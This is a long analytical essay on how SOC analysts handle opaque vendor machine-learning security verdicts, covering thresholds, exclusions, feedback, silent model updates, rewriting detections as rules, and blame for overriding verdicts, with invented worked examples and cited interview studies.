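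Microsoft describes errors only in words. It warns that "anomalous token", which flags odd use of the digital pass that keeps someone signed in, has a "higher than normal chance" of false positives at the low and medium risk levels. It doesn't give the normal rate, so a SOC can't tell from the warning how many false positives to expect.

Vectra AI's product monitors networks and cloud accounts and ranks each machine or account by a single Urgency score. Vectra AI lists nine factors behind the ranking, including how rare and severe the detections are, how quickly they follow one another, and how important the machine is. It doesn't give their weights, and it cautions that no single factor determines the score. An analyst can therefore learn that rare activity helped raise a laptop's rank, but not whether the laptop would have ranked high without it. One finance-sector customer had asked the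 company to "[g]ive me transparency of your scoring". Vectra AI presents the Urgency score as a response to such feedback, and naming the factors partly meets that request.

Vectra AI also claims that its yes-or-no "prioritized" status "cannot be misinterpreted", but an analyst could easily take "not prioritized" to mean harmless. In a story in Vectra AI's *Triage best practices*, this would be a mistake. An analyst called Alice looks through detections on machines the product has not prioritized and concludes that Bob's machine has been compromised, probably only briefly. She leaves it alone, but the next day she sees two more detections, starts to respond and traces the infection to a malicious advertisement.

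CrowdStrike says the machine learning in its endpoint product, Falcon, examines a file's metadata and features extracted from programs. Datadog, whose monitoring service takes in alerts from SentinelOne's endpoint product, says in *SentinelOne Threats* that the product labels a threat "malicious" if its confidence is very high and "suspicious" if it is lower, and that customers cannot change that confidence level.

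None of this documentation gives weights or error rates. The error rates would probably be more useful. A table of weights would do little to help an analyst close an alert, but a manager who knew that, say, 30 percent of "medium" verdicts were wrong could decide whether the team should investigate them all.

### Thresholds, exclusions and filters

A threshold changes how the product responds to a score without changing the score. In Falcon, customers can set separate thresholds for detecting and blocking files, each to Disabled, Cautious, Moderate or Aggressive. On Aggressive, the product reports even files that the model rates as only slightly suspicious, while on Cautious it reports only those rated malicious with very high confidence. The detection setting must be at least as strong as the blocking setting, so a team can let a doubtful file run and still receive an alert. A sample configuration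 in Pulumi's *crowdstrike.PreventionPolicyWindows* (2025) does this for Microsoft Office files by setting detection to Moderate and blocking to Disabled.

In Entra, a customer can write a policy that requires a second proof of identity or a new password at a chosen risk level. The customer can also mark a location, such as an office, as trusted. This is one of the few documented controls that change the score itself, and it lowers the risk the model assigns to sign-ins from that location.

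An exclusion stops the product from acting on a verdict, however high the score. SonicWall's *CrowdStrike (CS): Exclusions*, a guide for customers who get Falcon through SonicWall, describes several kinds. A machine-learning exclusion stops detections and blocking for a chosen file path or for files signed with a trusted certificate, but Falcon still logs the activity. A sensor visibility exclusion also stops most of the logging, so an analyst who later suspects an intrusion will have few records to check. SonicWall recommends excluding a single program instead of a whole folder.

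SentinelOne's standard exclusions also leave monitoring on while suppressing alerts. Guardz's *Additional Notes for Exclusion Configuration via SentinelOne Console* explains that a customer can, for example, silence only the engine that inspects files and keep the one that watches behavior. By default, an exclusion silences every engine, and SentinelOne will not stop a real threat in the excluded path. Excluding everything a supplier has signed is riskier still. Such an exclusion would have covered the compromised 3CX phone app, which carried 3CX's genuine signature.

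Vectra AI's triage filters are milder. A detection that matches one no longer counts toward the machine's score, but analysts can still see it. The company advises against its older "whitelist" filters, which hide the detection completely. Vectra AI's *AI-Triage in Detail* gives the example of TeamViewer, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Most of its use is harmless, but a team that has hidden every TeamViewer detection won't see a detection when an intruder uses it.

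The product also creates its own filters, which take precedence over the customer's. Customers on the newer of its two interfaces can see the reason for each of these filters but can't turn them off. Vectra AI claims in *Why triage alerts* that this automatic filtering removes over 80 percent of the detections analysts would otherwise have to investigate. The figure doesn't show how many of the filtered detections were attacks.

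### What a threshold costs, and what an exclusion costs

In this invented example, a product raises 1,000 alerts in a month, 10 of which are for real attacks. A backup server causes 800 of the alerts, all harmless. The SOC considers three ways to reduce the load.

| Change | Alerts left | Attacks among them | Precision | Attacks lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0 |
| Raise the threshold | 200 | 6 | 3% | 4 |
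| Exclude the backup server | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0 |
| Exclude only its usual nightly transfers | 300 | 10 | 3.3% | 0 |

If each alert takes 15 minutes, either of the first two changes cuts the work from 250 hours to 50. The exclusion looks better because it removes alerts the team knows are harmless, while the higher threshold removes all alerts with low scores, including four attacks.

But the exclusion missed no attacks only because no attacker used the backup server that month. If an intruder takes over the server the next month, the product will raise no alert, even if the model gives the activity its highest score. The exclusion would miss as many attacks as the threshold does only if four of the ten came through the server. Even one attack there could do more harm than the four the threshold misses, though, because a backup server holds copies of most of the company's data.

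The narrower exclusion takes another 25 hours a month, but the team still gets an alert if the server sends data to a new address or at an unusual time. That is probably worth the extra time for a server this valuable.

A real SOC can't fill in the last column so easily. Once it raises the threshold, nobody investigates the attacks that score below it, so its records show the tripled precision but not the missed attacks. Before raising the threshold, the team could estimate the loss by investigating a sample of the alerts that the change would suppress.

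### Does an analyst's correction reach the model?

Microsoft says that administrators' feedback on a risky sign-in affects how Entra assesses similar ones. Administrators can confirm that the sign-in was compromised, confirm that it was safe, or dismiss the risk. Microsoft tells them to use "confirm safe" for a false alarm and "dismiss" for what amounts to a benign trigger, such as a penetration test. After "confirm safe", Entra should stop treating similar sign-ins as risky, but after "dismiss" it should keep evaluating them. An analyst who uses the two options interchangeably to close tickets could therefore give Entra the wrong feedback.

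It is less clear how much the system learns from customers' feedback. According to *Dismiss user risk known issues*, an earlier version of this guidance, Microsoft passed the feedback to its machine-learning systems, but confirming one sign-in as safe did not by itself stop Entra from flagging later sign-ins with the same properties. The current wording is more encouraging, but Microsoft doesn't report how much feedback has reduced errors.

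Feedback on a user has a larger effect. If an administrator confirms that a user is safe, Entra removes the user's risk and starts relearning how that person normally signs in. For newly created users, Microsoft turns off the unfamiliar sign-in detection for at least five days while it learns their behavior. If relearning works the same way and an administrator clears a compromised account by mistake, that detection would be off for several days, and Entra might learn the intruder's habits as part of the user's normal behavior.

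The other vendors describe a weaker connection between customers' analysts and the model. Vectra AI says its customers' filters "don't change the underlying AI/ML models". CrowdStrike says its AI learns from continuous feedback from its own threat hunters, incident responders and managed service, but doesn't mention labels from customers' analysts. In Capture Client, SonicWall's endpoint product, the analyst's verdict is mainly a record for colleagues. Marking a threat as a false positive changes its status to benign but doesn't create an exclusion, according to SonicWall's *Capture Client Monitoring with Dashboard, Threats and Applications*. An analyst might reasonably expect the same alert not to come back and, if it does, conclude that the tool ignores corrections.

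None of these vendors documents a way for customers to retrain the main model. A team that wants to control every condition has to write its own rule instead.

### Scores that change without the customer

A vendor can change its model while the customer's network stays the same. Suppose a SIEM rule isolates a laptop whenever the vendor's score goes above 80, and the vendor releases a new model that scores the same events five points lower. Events that used to score between 81 and 85 no longer trigger the rule, although the customer hasn't edited it. The alert count falls, and the team may think attacks have become rarer.

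Vectra AI warns customers that it may add scoring factors, or change how existing ones influence the score, as attack trends shift. It doesn't promise in that notice to announce each change. Frequent updates are useful because attackers change their methods, but unannounced ones make scores from different months hard to compare. A SOC can watch for sudden changes in how many alerts fall in each score range, though it may struggle to tell whether a scoring update or a new attack caused them.

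Microsoft gave more warning of a change to Entra in 2026. Several low or medium alerts can now add up to a high risk score for a user, which they could not do before. The score depends on how many stages of an attack the alerts cover, how varied they are, how close together they occur, and whether different products raised them (Microsoft, 2026). The feature was off by default in its preview, according to the blog post *Unified Identity Risk Signals in Microsoft Entra ID Protection*, so customers had to turn it on.

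Microsoft told customers that they might see more blocked sign-ins as the feature rolled out, and that this would show the system "correctly identifying and stopping" attacks. An increase alone wouldn't show that, because blocked sign-ins would also increase if the new scoring locked out more employees by mistake. Microsoft also argues that a false positive is unlikely when different products raise several kinds of alert. This depends on the products making unrelated mistakes, and an approved penetration test could easily set off several alerts at once.

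An Entra score can change after an analyst has read it, even without a new model. Microsoft uses one model to assess a sign-in as it happens and another to reassess it later with more data, and the later assessment can close the risk.

Changes to the information around a model can be just as disruptive. On February 2, 2026, an outside reputation service wrongly classified a harmless file, and SentinelOne customers around the world received false alerts. Where customers had set the product to enforce such verdicts automatically, it cut their machines off from the network. SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) says that the company corrected its reputation feed and set every customer's software to allow the file. An analyst who saw only the alert could not have known that the mistake came from another company.

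CrowdStrike now gives customers some control over the timing of updates. According to TechTarget, it used to send 10 to 12 content updates a day to all customers at once. After a faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024, CrowdStrike (2024) promised customers notifications and more control over when and where updates arrive. Its documentation now describes settings that delay or pause updates in categories such as "rapid response" and "vulnerability management". The category names don't refer to machine-learning models, so it is unclear whether customers can use these settings to delay a new model. Customers who pause updates also go without the newest detections.

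### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Vendors have reason to worry about evasion, because an attacker who knew a model's exact weights could adjust malware until its score fell just below the threshold. Secrecy makes this harder, but an attacker who gets a copy of the product can test variations and see which ones it blocks.

Vendors also publish details that would help an attacker. Microsoft discloses its minimum learning period for new users, and Vectra AI has described a pattern that its automatic filters treat as benign: dozens of machines contacting the same destination through the same kind of hidden tunnel for at least 14 days, with no other sign of compromise. Elastic publishes the full text of many of its rules. These companies evidently think that helping customers understand a detection is sometimes worth the help it gives attackers. Publishing error rates would help attackers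 less than these disclosures do, because knowing that a third of "medium" verdicts are wrong doesn't show an attacker how to cause a wrong verdict.

Trade secrets are a more convincing reason to withhold weights and training methods, which a competitor could copy, but they don't explain everything hidden from customers. Entra customers without Microsoft's P2 license see many detections only as "Additional risk detected", with no details, while P2 customers can read the explanation. A competitor or an attacker could also buy a P2 license. Microsoft is charging for the explanation, so an analyst gets a more opaque verdict simply because their company has the cheaper license.

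Because customers share a model, vendors have good reason not to let each of them retrain it. CrowdStrike says it trains its AI on trillions of events. Behavior that is normal at one company may be an attack at another, and an intruder who got into one customer's console might label malware as safe for everyone. Vendors can avoid these problems by keeping customers' changes out of the shared model and adding a local layer, as Vectra AI does with filters and Microsoft does with each user's baseline. They can still tell customers when the shared model changes.

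A vendor may also not know its error rate. It would have to rely on the labels customers assign when they close alerts, which are sometimes careless, and the rate would differ between networks. That is a reason to publish a range and explain the method. But vendors have a commercial incentive not to, because the first to admit that a fifth of its verdicts are wrong would give competitors an argument to use in their sales pitches.

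### What independent tests can add

Buyers can get some independent evidence from MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, in which MITRE staff imitate the methods of known attackers step by step and publish what each participating product detected. MITRE doesn't rank the products or name a winner, though vendors often claim to have won. The early rounds didn't count false positives, so a product that raised an alert about everything could have looked excellent. In 2024, MITRE added harmless activity to the test and began to report false positives.

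AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, tests products against large numbers of malicious files and web addresses and measures how many they stop. It also counts false alarms on harmless files, and too many can keep a product from winning an award. In its business tests, vendors may change their products' settings, and the laboratory publishes those settings. Buyers benefit from comparing them with their own, because a product tested on its most aggressive setting may catch less and raise fewer false alarms on the setting they use.

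These tests are good at exposing weak products, but a SOC can't use them to predict what share of its own alerts will be attacks. Suppose a laboratory tests a product on 1,000 malicious files and 1,000 harmless ones, and it flags 990 of the malicious files and one of the harmless ones. Almost every alert in the test is correct. At a company that handles 100,000 harmless files and 10 malicious ones, the same error rates would produce about 100 false alarms and 10 correct alerts, a precision of about 9 percent.

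The company's error rates would probably differ too. A laboratory's harmless files don't include an old program written by someone in the company's finance department. Its test network has no nightly backups, and no furniture called a drop table, a name that matches a SQL command. Tests of malware protection also provide little evidence about the accuracy of a user risk score such as Entra's.

A trial on the buyer's own network can fill some of these gaps. Microsoft recommends running Entra policies in report-only mode first, which shows whom they would have affected without blocking anyone. SentinelOne can also detect threats without stopping them, but Sherweb, a reseller, recommends this only for a short learning phase because threats will run until somebody intervenes. A month of alerts from such a trial would give the SOC a fair idea of how many are false. The SOC would have to stage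 its own attacks to learn what the product misses.

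## Why do detection engineers rewrite learned detections as rules?

Detection engineers rewrite a learned detection as a rule because they can read the rule, test it, correct it and explain it without the vendor's help. They give up some coverage, since a rule catches only the behavior its author described. How often SOCs do this is unknown. Researchers have interviewed practitioners about how they write rules and how rules compare with models, but those interviews don't follow anyone from a model's alerts to a finished rule.

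### What an engineer can do with a rule

Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, of whom ten used both rules and machine learning, four used only rules and four used only machine learning. One researcher who used both said that in industry a rule-based system "can cover over 90% detection", which leaves the rest to models. The researcher had two years' experience and was guessing, and it isn't clear what the 90% is a share of. If it is a share of detected attacks, rules would score well even if they missed most new attacks, because teams mostly detect what they already know how to look for.

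Participants generally thought rules were better for behavior that someone can define exactly. One researcher's example was checking whether somebody has tampered with an application's header, the block of information at the start of the file. An engineer can write that check directly, and a model would only be slower. A developer was less impressed by rules because some attacks show up only as a pattern across a long chain of program activity.

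Rules are also quicker to correct. A security engineer explained that "you can always add another clause to the rule", whereas correcting a model means collecting a lot of data on the unusual case and retraining with it. One manager worried about needing 1,000 samples to retrain a model, far more than a SOC has if it has seen an attack only twice. Customers of commercial products usually can't retrain the main model.

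The researcher who gave the 90 percent estimate described writing a simple rule for fast defense against a new threat, then working on something longer-lasting, so the rule comes before the model. An engineer who rewrites a learned detection starts with the model, but does so for a similar reason, because the team can change a rule the same day.

A rule is also easier to show to a customer. One interviewee in *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) said that when an attack is in the news, customers ask their provider whether it has "coverage" for it. A provider with a rule can show them the condition and the date it went live, while one using a vendor's model may have to repeat the vendor's assurance.

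Mink's participants thought that once rules are in use, attackers can evade them more easily than machine learning, because someone who sends enough traffic can work out what sets off an alert. Five participants worried about how well rules withstand deliberate attack, compared with three for machine learning. But handwritten rules have no training data for an attacker to corrupt with bad examples. Most participants didn't see these differences as a reason to choose one tool over the other. The common view was that the two should be used together, and one participant said that machine-learning systems "will not replace the traditional deterministic solutions" but will complement them.

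### From fifty detections to one condition

The following example is invented but follows ordinary rule-writing practice. A company had 60 incidents last year in which an employee opened a malicious document. A vendor's model caught 50 of them and raised 400 false alarms. The SOC learned of the other ten in other ways.

The detection engineer begins by collecting the 50 incidents that analysts confirmed, with the logs from each machine. The engineer needs to know what happened on the machines, so the model's scores are not much use. Tickets that somebody closed without investigating are no use either. The engineer reads 30 of the incidents closely and sets the other 20 aside for testing.

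In 21 of the 30 attacks, an Office program started PowerShell, which soon connected to an address outside the company. The other nine have little in common. The engineer doesn't know whether the model relied on this behavior, but doesn't need to, because the rule can detect the attacks without imitating the model.

The engineer then writes the condition:

```
NAME     Office program uses PowerShell to reach the internet
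WHEN     Word, Excel or Outlook starts PowerShell
AND      PowerShell connects to an outside address within 60 seconds
UNLESS   the computer is FIN-07
         and the address is the exchange-rate server
         and the time is between 01:00 and 02:00
THEN     raise at most one alert per computer per hour
REASON FOR EXCEPTION   nightly exchange-rate update
OWNER    detection team
REVIEW   in six months
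```

The engineer added the exception after running the first draft on a year of old logs, where it fired every night on a finance spreadsheet that fetches exchange rates. A broader exception, such as "unless the computer is in finance", would have been quicker to write, but it would also have silenced the alert on the clerk's laptop from the invoice attack described earlier. With the narrow exception, the rule raises five false alarms in the year's logs. It also finds 14 of the 20 incidents that the engineer had set aside, or 70 percent, the same share as in the 30 incidents used to write it. If it had found only five, the engineer would have known that the condition fitted those 30 too closely.

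A colleague reads the rule before it goes live, which several of Vermeer's interviewees described as the "four eyes" principle. The team might then run the rule for a few weeks without letting it block anything. At the six-month review, somebody should check that the spreadsheet still exists and that the rule still detects a staged attack.

### What the rewrite gains and loses

In total, the invented rule detects 35 of the 60 incidents.

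| | Model | Rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Incidents caught, out of 60 | 50 | 35 |
| False alarms | 400 | 5 |
| Total alerts | 450 | 40 |
| Precision | 11% | 88% |
| Analyst time at 15 minutes per alert | 112.5 hours | 10 hours |

Precision rises from 11 to 88 percent, and the SOC saves more than 100 hours, but it also misses 15 incidents that the model caught. The engineer couldn't describe the shared behavior of these attacks, so they may well include the subtle ones that practitioners value a model for catching.

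Suppose the model's alerts include all of the rule's alerts. The other 410 then contain the 15 incidents the rule misses, a precision of just under 4 percent. Investigating all 410 would take 102.5 hours, or almost seven hours for each extra incident. A company would spend seven hours to stop someone copying its customer database, but perhaps not to remove an unwanted browser toolbar.

The SOC can use both the rule and the model by putting the rule's 40 alerts in a priority queue and the model's remaining alerts in a slower one. But if analysts never reach the slower queue, the SOC still misses the 15 incidents, even though the model is running.

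### How SOCs judge their rules

Vermeer and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals from nine organizations between June 2020 and March 2022. All wrote or changed rules for signature-based network tools, or managed that work. Seven worked at the same cybersecurity company, and most of the others were fairly senior. The interviews are good evidence about how people manage rules, but they contain little about machine learning.

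The table shows how many participants mentioned some of the criteria for a good rule or set of rules.

| Criterion | Participants out of 17 |
|---|---:|
| How specific the rule is to its threat | 17 |
| How many alerts it raises | 17 |
| Coverage of threats by the whole set of rules | 15 |
| How many false positives it raises | 16 |
| Readable syntax and structure | 6 |
| False negatives (missed attacks) | 3 |

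These priorities favor the invented rule over the model. Everyone cares about the number of alerts, but only three people named missed attacks as a main concern. Most of them care about coverage, but they usually judge it by which threats have a rule, not by how many attacks the rules miss. Vermeer and colleagues also found hardly any process for learning from missed attacks. A SOC that works this way would notice the 100 hours saved but might never learn about the 15 missed incidents.

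Participants struggled with how specific to make a rule. One wanted to write as few rules as possible for web shells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server, and hoped one rule might cover 80 percent of them. Another warned that a rule can fit the first published example of an attack so closely that it misses the variants. Participants also relaxed their standards for serious threats, and one incident responder would accept a 50 percent false-positive rate to catch something truly malicious quickly.

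Engineers at the cybersecurity company tested new rules mainly for noise, by running them on the traffic of several of their largest customers. If a rule raised no alerts, they assumed it was well written and put it into production. This guards against floods of alerts, but a rule with a spelling mistake in its condition would also raise none. The engineers couldn't reliably check for this, because they couldn't count on a real attack turning up during the test. An engineer who rewrites a learned detection, however, can test the rule on attacks from the model's confirmed incidents.

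A new rule can flood a SOC with alerts even when it is readable and has an obvious purpose. A commercial supplier once added a rule that raised an alert on any use of SMB1, an outdated file-sharing protocol that attackers can exploit. Many companies still used SMB1 legitimately, and when the SOC loaded the rule, one participant said, "it broke everything". A colleague added that so many alerts can also bring down the database behind the SOC's tools.

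Participants generally disliked commercial rules, which they found noisy and often out of date, though some admitted that the rules provided coverage no small team could match. Customers can read these rules but can't easily correct them, because the supplier's next update undoes the changes. Their main option is to switch a rule off. Bought rules are similar to bought models in this respect, and the difficulty of correcting them helps explain why most of the organizations also wrote their own rules.

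One senior analyst suggested moving toward statistical models, baselines of normal behavior and artificial intelligence, and called this an improvement the whole field needs. The researchers' statement that no one proposed AI or machine learning as an important replacement for rules is therefore slightly too strong.

### Can better rules reduce the noise?

An engineer can often rewrite a noisy rule instead of switching it off. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial SOC's rules over 390 days, using about 290,000 rule versions, roughly 30 million alerts from two customers, and reports on 42 incidents. Excluding rules that the SOC used only as background information, just 791 raised any alerts. About 80 percent of those raised less than one alert a day, and a small number of rules caused most of the work.

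The researchers read 54 noisy rules, looked for ways to improve them and checked their ideas with two experienced rule writers. They arrived at six principles:

- detect the malicious behavior itself, not something that merely tends to accompany it
- where possible, raise an alert only if the attack succeeded
- limit how often the rule can repeat an alert
- add exceptions for known harmless traffic
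- match the part of an attack that stays the same across variants
- don't depend on that part appearing in one exact position

One rule in the study raised an alert whenever someone requested the administrator page of ColdFusion, a product for building websites. Most of its false positives involved servers that didn't run ColdFusion. The researchers proposed pairing the rule with a second one that checks the server's reply, so that the analyst sees an alert only if the server returned the page.

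To measure the effect of each principle, the researchers compared 182 rules in six groups, each containing rules that detected similar attacks. In the largest group, rules that detected the malicious behavior directly raised 78 percent fewer unnecessary alerts than rules that relied on an indirect sign. Among nine rules for attacks on Log4j, widely used logging software, limiting repeated alerts was associated with 99 percent fewer unnecessary alerts, and checking whether the attack succeeded with 36 percent fewer. Nine rules are too few for much confidence in either figure. Matching a broader characteristic helps a rule catch variants of an attack, but rules that did this raised more unnecessary alerts in three of the groups.

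Exceptions had no significant effect in any group. This is surprising because practitioners readily talk about adding them, but very few of the rules had exceptions, so the comparison was weak. Engineers may also add exceptions mainly to rules that are already noisy, and an exception that helps on one network may do nothing on another.

To test the principles, one of the SOC's analysts used them to rewrite some of its noisiest rules. On a public set of recorded attacks, the new versions raised 52 alerts where the originals had raised 669, and they still detected the attacks that had succeeded. The SOC then ran both versions for 27 days, and the new ones raised 167,245 (98 percent) fewer alerts.

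The new rules probably cut analysts' work by less than 98 percent, because many of the eliminated alerts would have been repeats that an analyst could close as a group. The rules are also designed to ignore many failed attacks, which suits this SOC because it reports only attacks with at least one successful step. The live trial counted alerts but did not measure whether the rules missed any incidents. Still, the result shows that a team can greatly reduce the noise from rules it can edit.

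### When nobody knows what a rule is for

A rule that anyone can read may still be hard to understand. In Mink's interviews, the manager who compared machine-learning alerts to a check-engine light said that when a rule puzzles his staff, they ask "Who wrote the signature?" and go and find that person. Only two of the 18 participants brought up usability problems with rules, far fewer than for machine learning.

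Teuwen and colleagues had the same difficulty with a rule that takes a few seconds to read. It raises an alert when a program inside the network identifies itself to a website as "Go-http-client", the default name for programs written in the Go language. Some malware does this, but so does a lot of ordinary software. The researchers could find no documentation of the rule's origin, so they guessed that its author had accepted more false alerts to catch more malware.

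The clauses that make a rule easy to correct can also make it harder to follow. Another rule in the study detects downloads of programs with short, random-looking names. It has exceptions for several antivirus companies, one of Google's hosting services and what seems to be a games company. Each exception was probably a sensible way to prevent a false alarm.

Vermeer's participants asked for better documentation more often than any other improvement, though only six of the 17 mentioned it. They wanted a record of what had changed and what colleagues had already tried.

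A rule has the greatest advantage over a model when it is short and its author is easy to ask about it. Checking that a complicated rule is correct can take as much work as checking a model. The researcher who gave the 90 percent estimate said he tests both on historical data, in "basically the same process".

### How long does a rule last?

The check-engine manager said that even his best people's signatures lasted no more than 30 to 90 days. He expected models to last only a little longer, at least 90 days and perhaps as much as six months. His main objection to rules was that keeping them current takes an "army of analysts". If he is right, an engineer who rewrites a learned detection as a rule will have to update it every few months.

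The incident records in Teuwen's study suggest that some rules last much longer. Ten of the 42 incidents were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, and one of those rules had gone more than nine years without an update. One rule, last changed in 2014, was written for Zeus, a family of malware that generates long lists of random-looking web domains to contact its operators. The rule detects repeated failed attempts to reach such domains. It caught an infection by different malware that used the same method, and it caused hardly any unnecessary work.

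New rules also mattered, since in four of the 42 incidents the only rule that raised an alert was less than eight days old. How long a rule stays useful probably depends on what it describes. A rule that lists an attacker's current server stops being useful when the attacker moves to another, but one that describes a technique many attackers share can work for years. The manager may have been thinking mostly of short-lived rules.

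Lists of bad addresses and domains can still be useful, however. In Teuwen's study, rules that looked for particular domains helped detect 32 of the 42 incidents. The proportion would probably be lower elsewhere, because the larger customer mainly monitored its domain-name servers, which gave those rules an advantage. One of Vermeer's participants called such lists "worthless", and others disliked how quickly they go out of date, but Teuwen's result is a reason not to delete them all.

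Most SOCs don't appear to have large teams maintaining their rules. Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, analyzed more than 62 million alerts and found that most rules never changed after they were written. They also found that 0.5 percent of the rules accounted for more than 80 percent of the alerts and incidents. A team could therefore concentrate its upkeep on a few rules, but switching off the noisy ones is risky because they may also be the ones that find attacks.

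### Language models as rule writers

Machine learning could take over some of this work by writing the rules. Mink and colleagues propose that analysts supply a few initial rules, a model search past data for more, and analysts review its suggestions. The SOC would get some of the model's ability to find patterns, in a form its staff can read and edit. The researchers suggest this as a direction for future work and did not test it.

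Some engineers have tried the simpler approach of asking a language model to write a rule. Thurner and colleagues interviewed SOC practitioners about language models between January 2025 and April 2026. One security engineer called rule writing time-consuming and labor-intensive. Another had used a language model to create detection rules and found that it "didn't always work perfectly", because it lacked knowledge of the particular security products and mixed things up. Many participants found general-purpose models too generic for rule writing, as one analyst had for triage.

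They reported similar problems with search queries, which many SIEM rules run on a schedule. A red-team member found that ChatGPT didn't work very well for security purposes, while a chief information security officer was pleased with the query writer built into his SIEM. The built-in tool may have had better information about the SIEM's query language and data. These are individual experiences with different products, and the study did not test any of the rules or queries.

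Several participants also objected to letting a language model raise alarms directly, because it may answer the same question differently the next time. One said that you "cannot roll the dice when generating alarms". Using the model to write a rule avoids most of this problem. The model's drafts may still vary, but once an engineer approves one, the SIEM applies the same condition to every event.

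The engineer can also read the draft and run it on old logs before it affects anyone, which isn't possible with an opaque verdict that arrives in the middle of a shift. But the test has to include known attacks, because if a language model invents the name of a log field, the rule may never fire. A test that looks only for noise, like the one at Vermeer's cybersecurity company, would pass that rule.

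## Who is blamed when a verdict is followed or overridden?

Analysts are most exposed to blame when they close an alert that a tool correctly called malicious, because the ticket shows both the warning and who rejected it. This gives them a reason to escalate alerts they believe are harmless. Interviews suggest that some analysts at managed security providers do this, but the South Florida tickets mostly show the opposite. Fear of being blamed for a false alarm can also make people keep quiet.

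### Four outcomes, and who notices them

An analyst can follow or override a verdict, and either decision can be right or wrong. The consequences also depend on what the verdict was.

| Analyst's decision | Tool said "malicious" | Tool said "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it, rightly | The SOC contains an attack | Nothing happens |
| Followed it, wrongly | Needless escalation, which the analyst can blame on the tool | Missed attack, which the analyst can blame on the tool |
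| Overrode it, rightly | The analyst closes a harmless alert, and nobody hears about it | The analyst finds an attack the tool missed |
| Overrode it, wrongly | Missed attack, with the analyst's name on the ticket | Needless escalation, on the analyst's judgment alone |

After a breach, investigators work backward through the logs to the first warning and find out who closed it. Nobody investigates a needless escalation in the same way. It might take a second-tier analyst 20 minutes and leave a clerk without a laptop for an afternoon. Three hundred of these in a year would take up 100 hours of second-tier analysts' time, but none would seem worth investigating on its own.

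*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) formally models a person who faces an extra personal penalty for departing from an algorithm's recommendation and turning out to be wrong, for example because departures trigger audits or a backlash. In the model, this penalty leads people to follow recommendations more often than they otherwise would.

The effect is easy to work out for a SOC. Let *p* be the chance that an event is an attack, after the analyst has considered the verdict and the logs. A missed attack costs the organization *M* and a needless escalation costs it *E*. Closing the alert is the better choice on average if

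*pM* < (1 − *p*)*E*, or *p* < *E* / (*E* + *M*).

If a missed attack does 49 times as much harm as a needless escalation, the analyst should close any alert with less than a 2 percent chance of being an attack. But if the tool has labeled the alert malicious, and wrongly overriding it would also harm the analyst personally by 50 times as much as a needless escalation, the cutoff falls to 1 percent. The analyst then escalates alerts with a 1 to 2 percent chance of being an attack, which the organization would be better off closing.

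If the tool's verdict is "benign", the extra penalty applies to a needless escalation instead. Even a small personal penalty, equal to *E*, raises the cutoff for escalating to 2 in 51, or about 4 percent. The analyst then leaves alone some events that the organization would want escalated. Blame for overriding can therefore lead analysts to accept a "benign" verdict, so it doesn't always make them more cautious about attacks.

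The model also implies that, under certain assumptions, a system should give a recommendation less often if people face worse consequences for departing from it. A SOC that punishes analysts for closing alerts labeled "malicious" should therefore require stronger evidence before applying that label.

This is theory, and it isn't about security. Some field evidence comes from tennis, where the Hawk-Eye camera system began to review umpires' calls. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compares umpires' decisions with and without review. With review, errors on balls that landed just out rose by about 14.5 percentage points relative to errors on balls that landed just in. Umpires had become more likely to call a close ball in, plausibly because a wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued and is harder to correct. Analysts might also change which mistakes they make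 once somebody can check their decisions, but the tennis study can't show which mistakes would become more common.

### Afraid not to raise the alarm

The clearest description of defensive escalation in a SOC comes from an engineer at a British managed security provider, who told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are "afraid not to raise" alarms with the customer. The researchers conclude that analysts at providers feel pressure to report anything suspicious to avoid appearing incompetent or incurring fines. They cite four interviewees for this, but only one was an analyst; the others were two engineers and a chief information security officer.

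The only quoted remark about fines came from the analyst among the four, who said that security teams exist to keep systems available "above all else", because fines start when a system isn't available to the customer. A missed attack can take a system down, and so can an analyst who isolates a healthy server. Fines for downtime are therefore a reason to be careful about acting on a verdict as well as about ignoring one.

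A provider can often avoid both risks by reporting the alarm to the customer and leaving the decision to them. A lead analyst at another provider said his team had no authority to shut down communications on a customer's network. Reporting the alarm creates a record of the warning without interrupting the network. The customer then has to investigate the alarm, probably with less security expertise than the provider.

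Customers can resist attempts to reduce noise. A manager at a third provider described reviewing old tickets with customers to find noise, and said some of them respond that "we sort of want to know about this but we sort of don't." Fewer reports mean less work, but a customer who asks for fewer may later have to explain why nobody reported something important.

### What the South Florida tickets show

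Analysts at the South Florida university had to put their names on their reports. Banstola and colleagues write that an analyst who closes a ticket is responsible for the decision even if the AI assistant supplied wrong information. If this made the analysts defensive, there should be signs of it in the 108 tickets.

Analysts didn't escalate more than the assistant advised. They often deleted its recommended action, but the researchers found no ticket on which an analyst added or strengthened one. Analysts also usually replaced the assistant's "uncertain" verdicts and expressions of doubt with something firmer, although someone who wanted protection against a later inquiry would have had good reason to keep the doubt.

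On 51 of the tickets, the analysts added their own screenshots to the report as evidence. These could protect an analyst in a later inquiry, but they also help the next person who reads the ticket, and the records can't show which reason mattered more.

The time from loading a ticket into the assistant to closing it ranged from about two minutes to roughly five days. The researchers attribute the long times to interruptions. Leaving a ticket open can also be a way to avoid signing a decision, but there is no evidence that anyone was stalling.

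These tickets are a reason to doubt that responsibility always leads to defensive escalation. They are weaker evidence about blame for overriding an AI system, because only the research team could see the assistant's logs, so the SOC's managers couldn't check whether an analyst had deleted a recommendation. Many commercial products show their verdict in the same console as the analyst's decision, and analysts might be more hesitant to override a verdict there. The university's analysts also worked for their own institution and didn't have to worry about losing a customer.

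### When the false alarm is the embarrassment

In 2018, attackers stole patient data from SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics in Singapore. The manager in charge of security incident response delayed reporting the attack. According to Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI's 400-page report basically says attack could've been mitigated* (2019), the official inquiry found that he expected more pressure on himself and his team once management knew. It also found evidence that he thought a false alarm "would not reflect well" on them in the organization's eyes.

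HRD's *SingHealth cyber-attack inquiry* quotes his testimony that he had asked himself, "If I report the matter, what do I get?" He expected more people to chase him for updates. He also believed that senior management at his employer, the health ministry's IT company, should raise the alarm.

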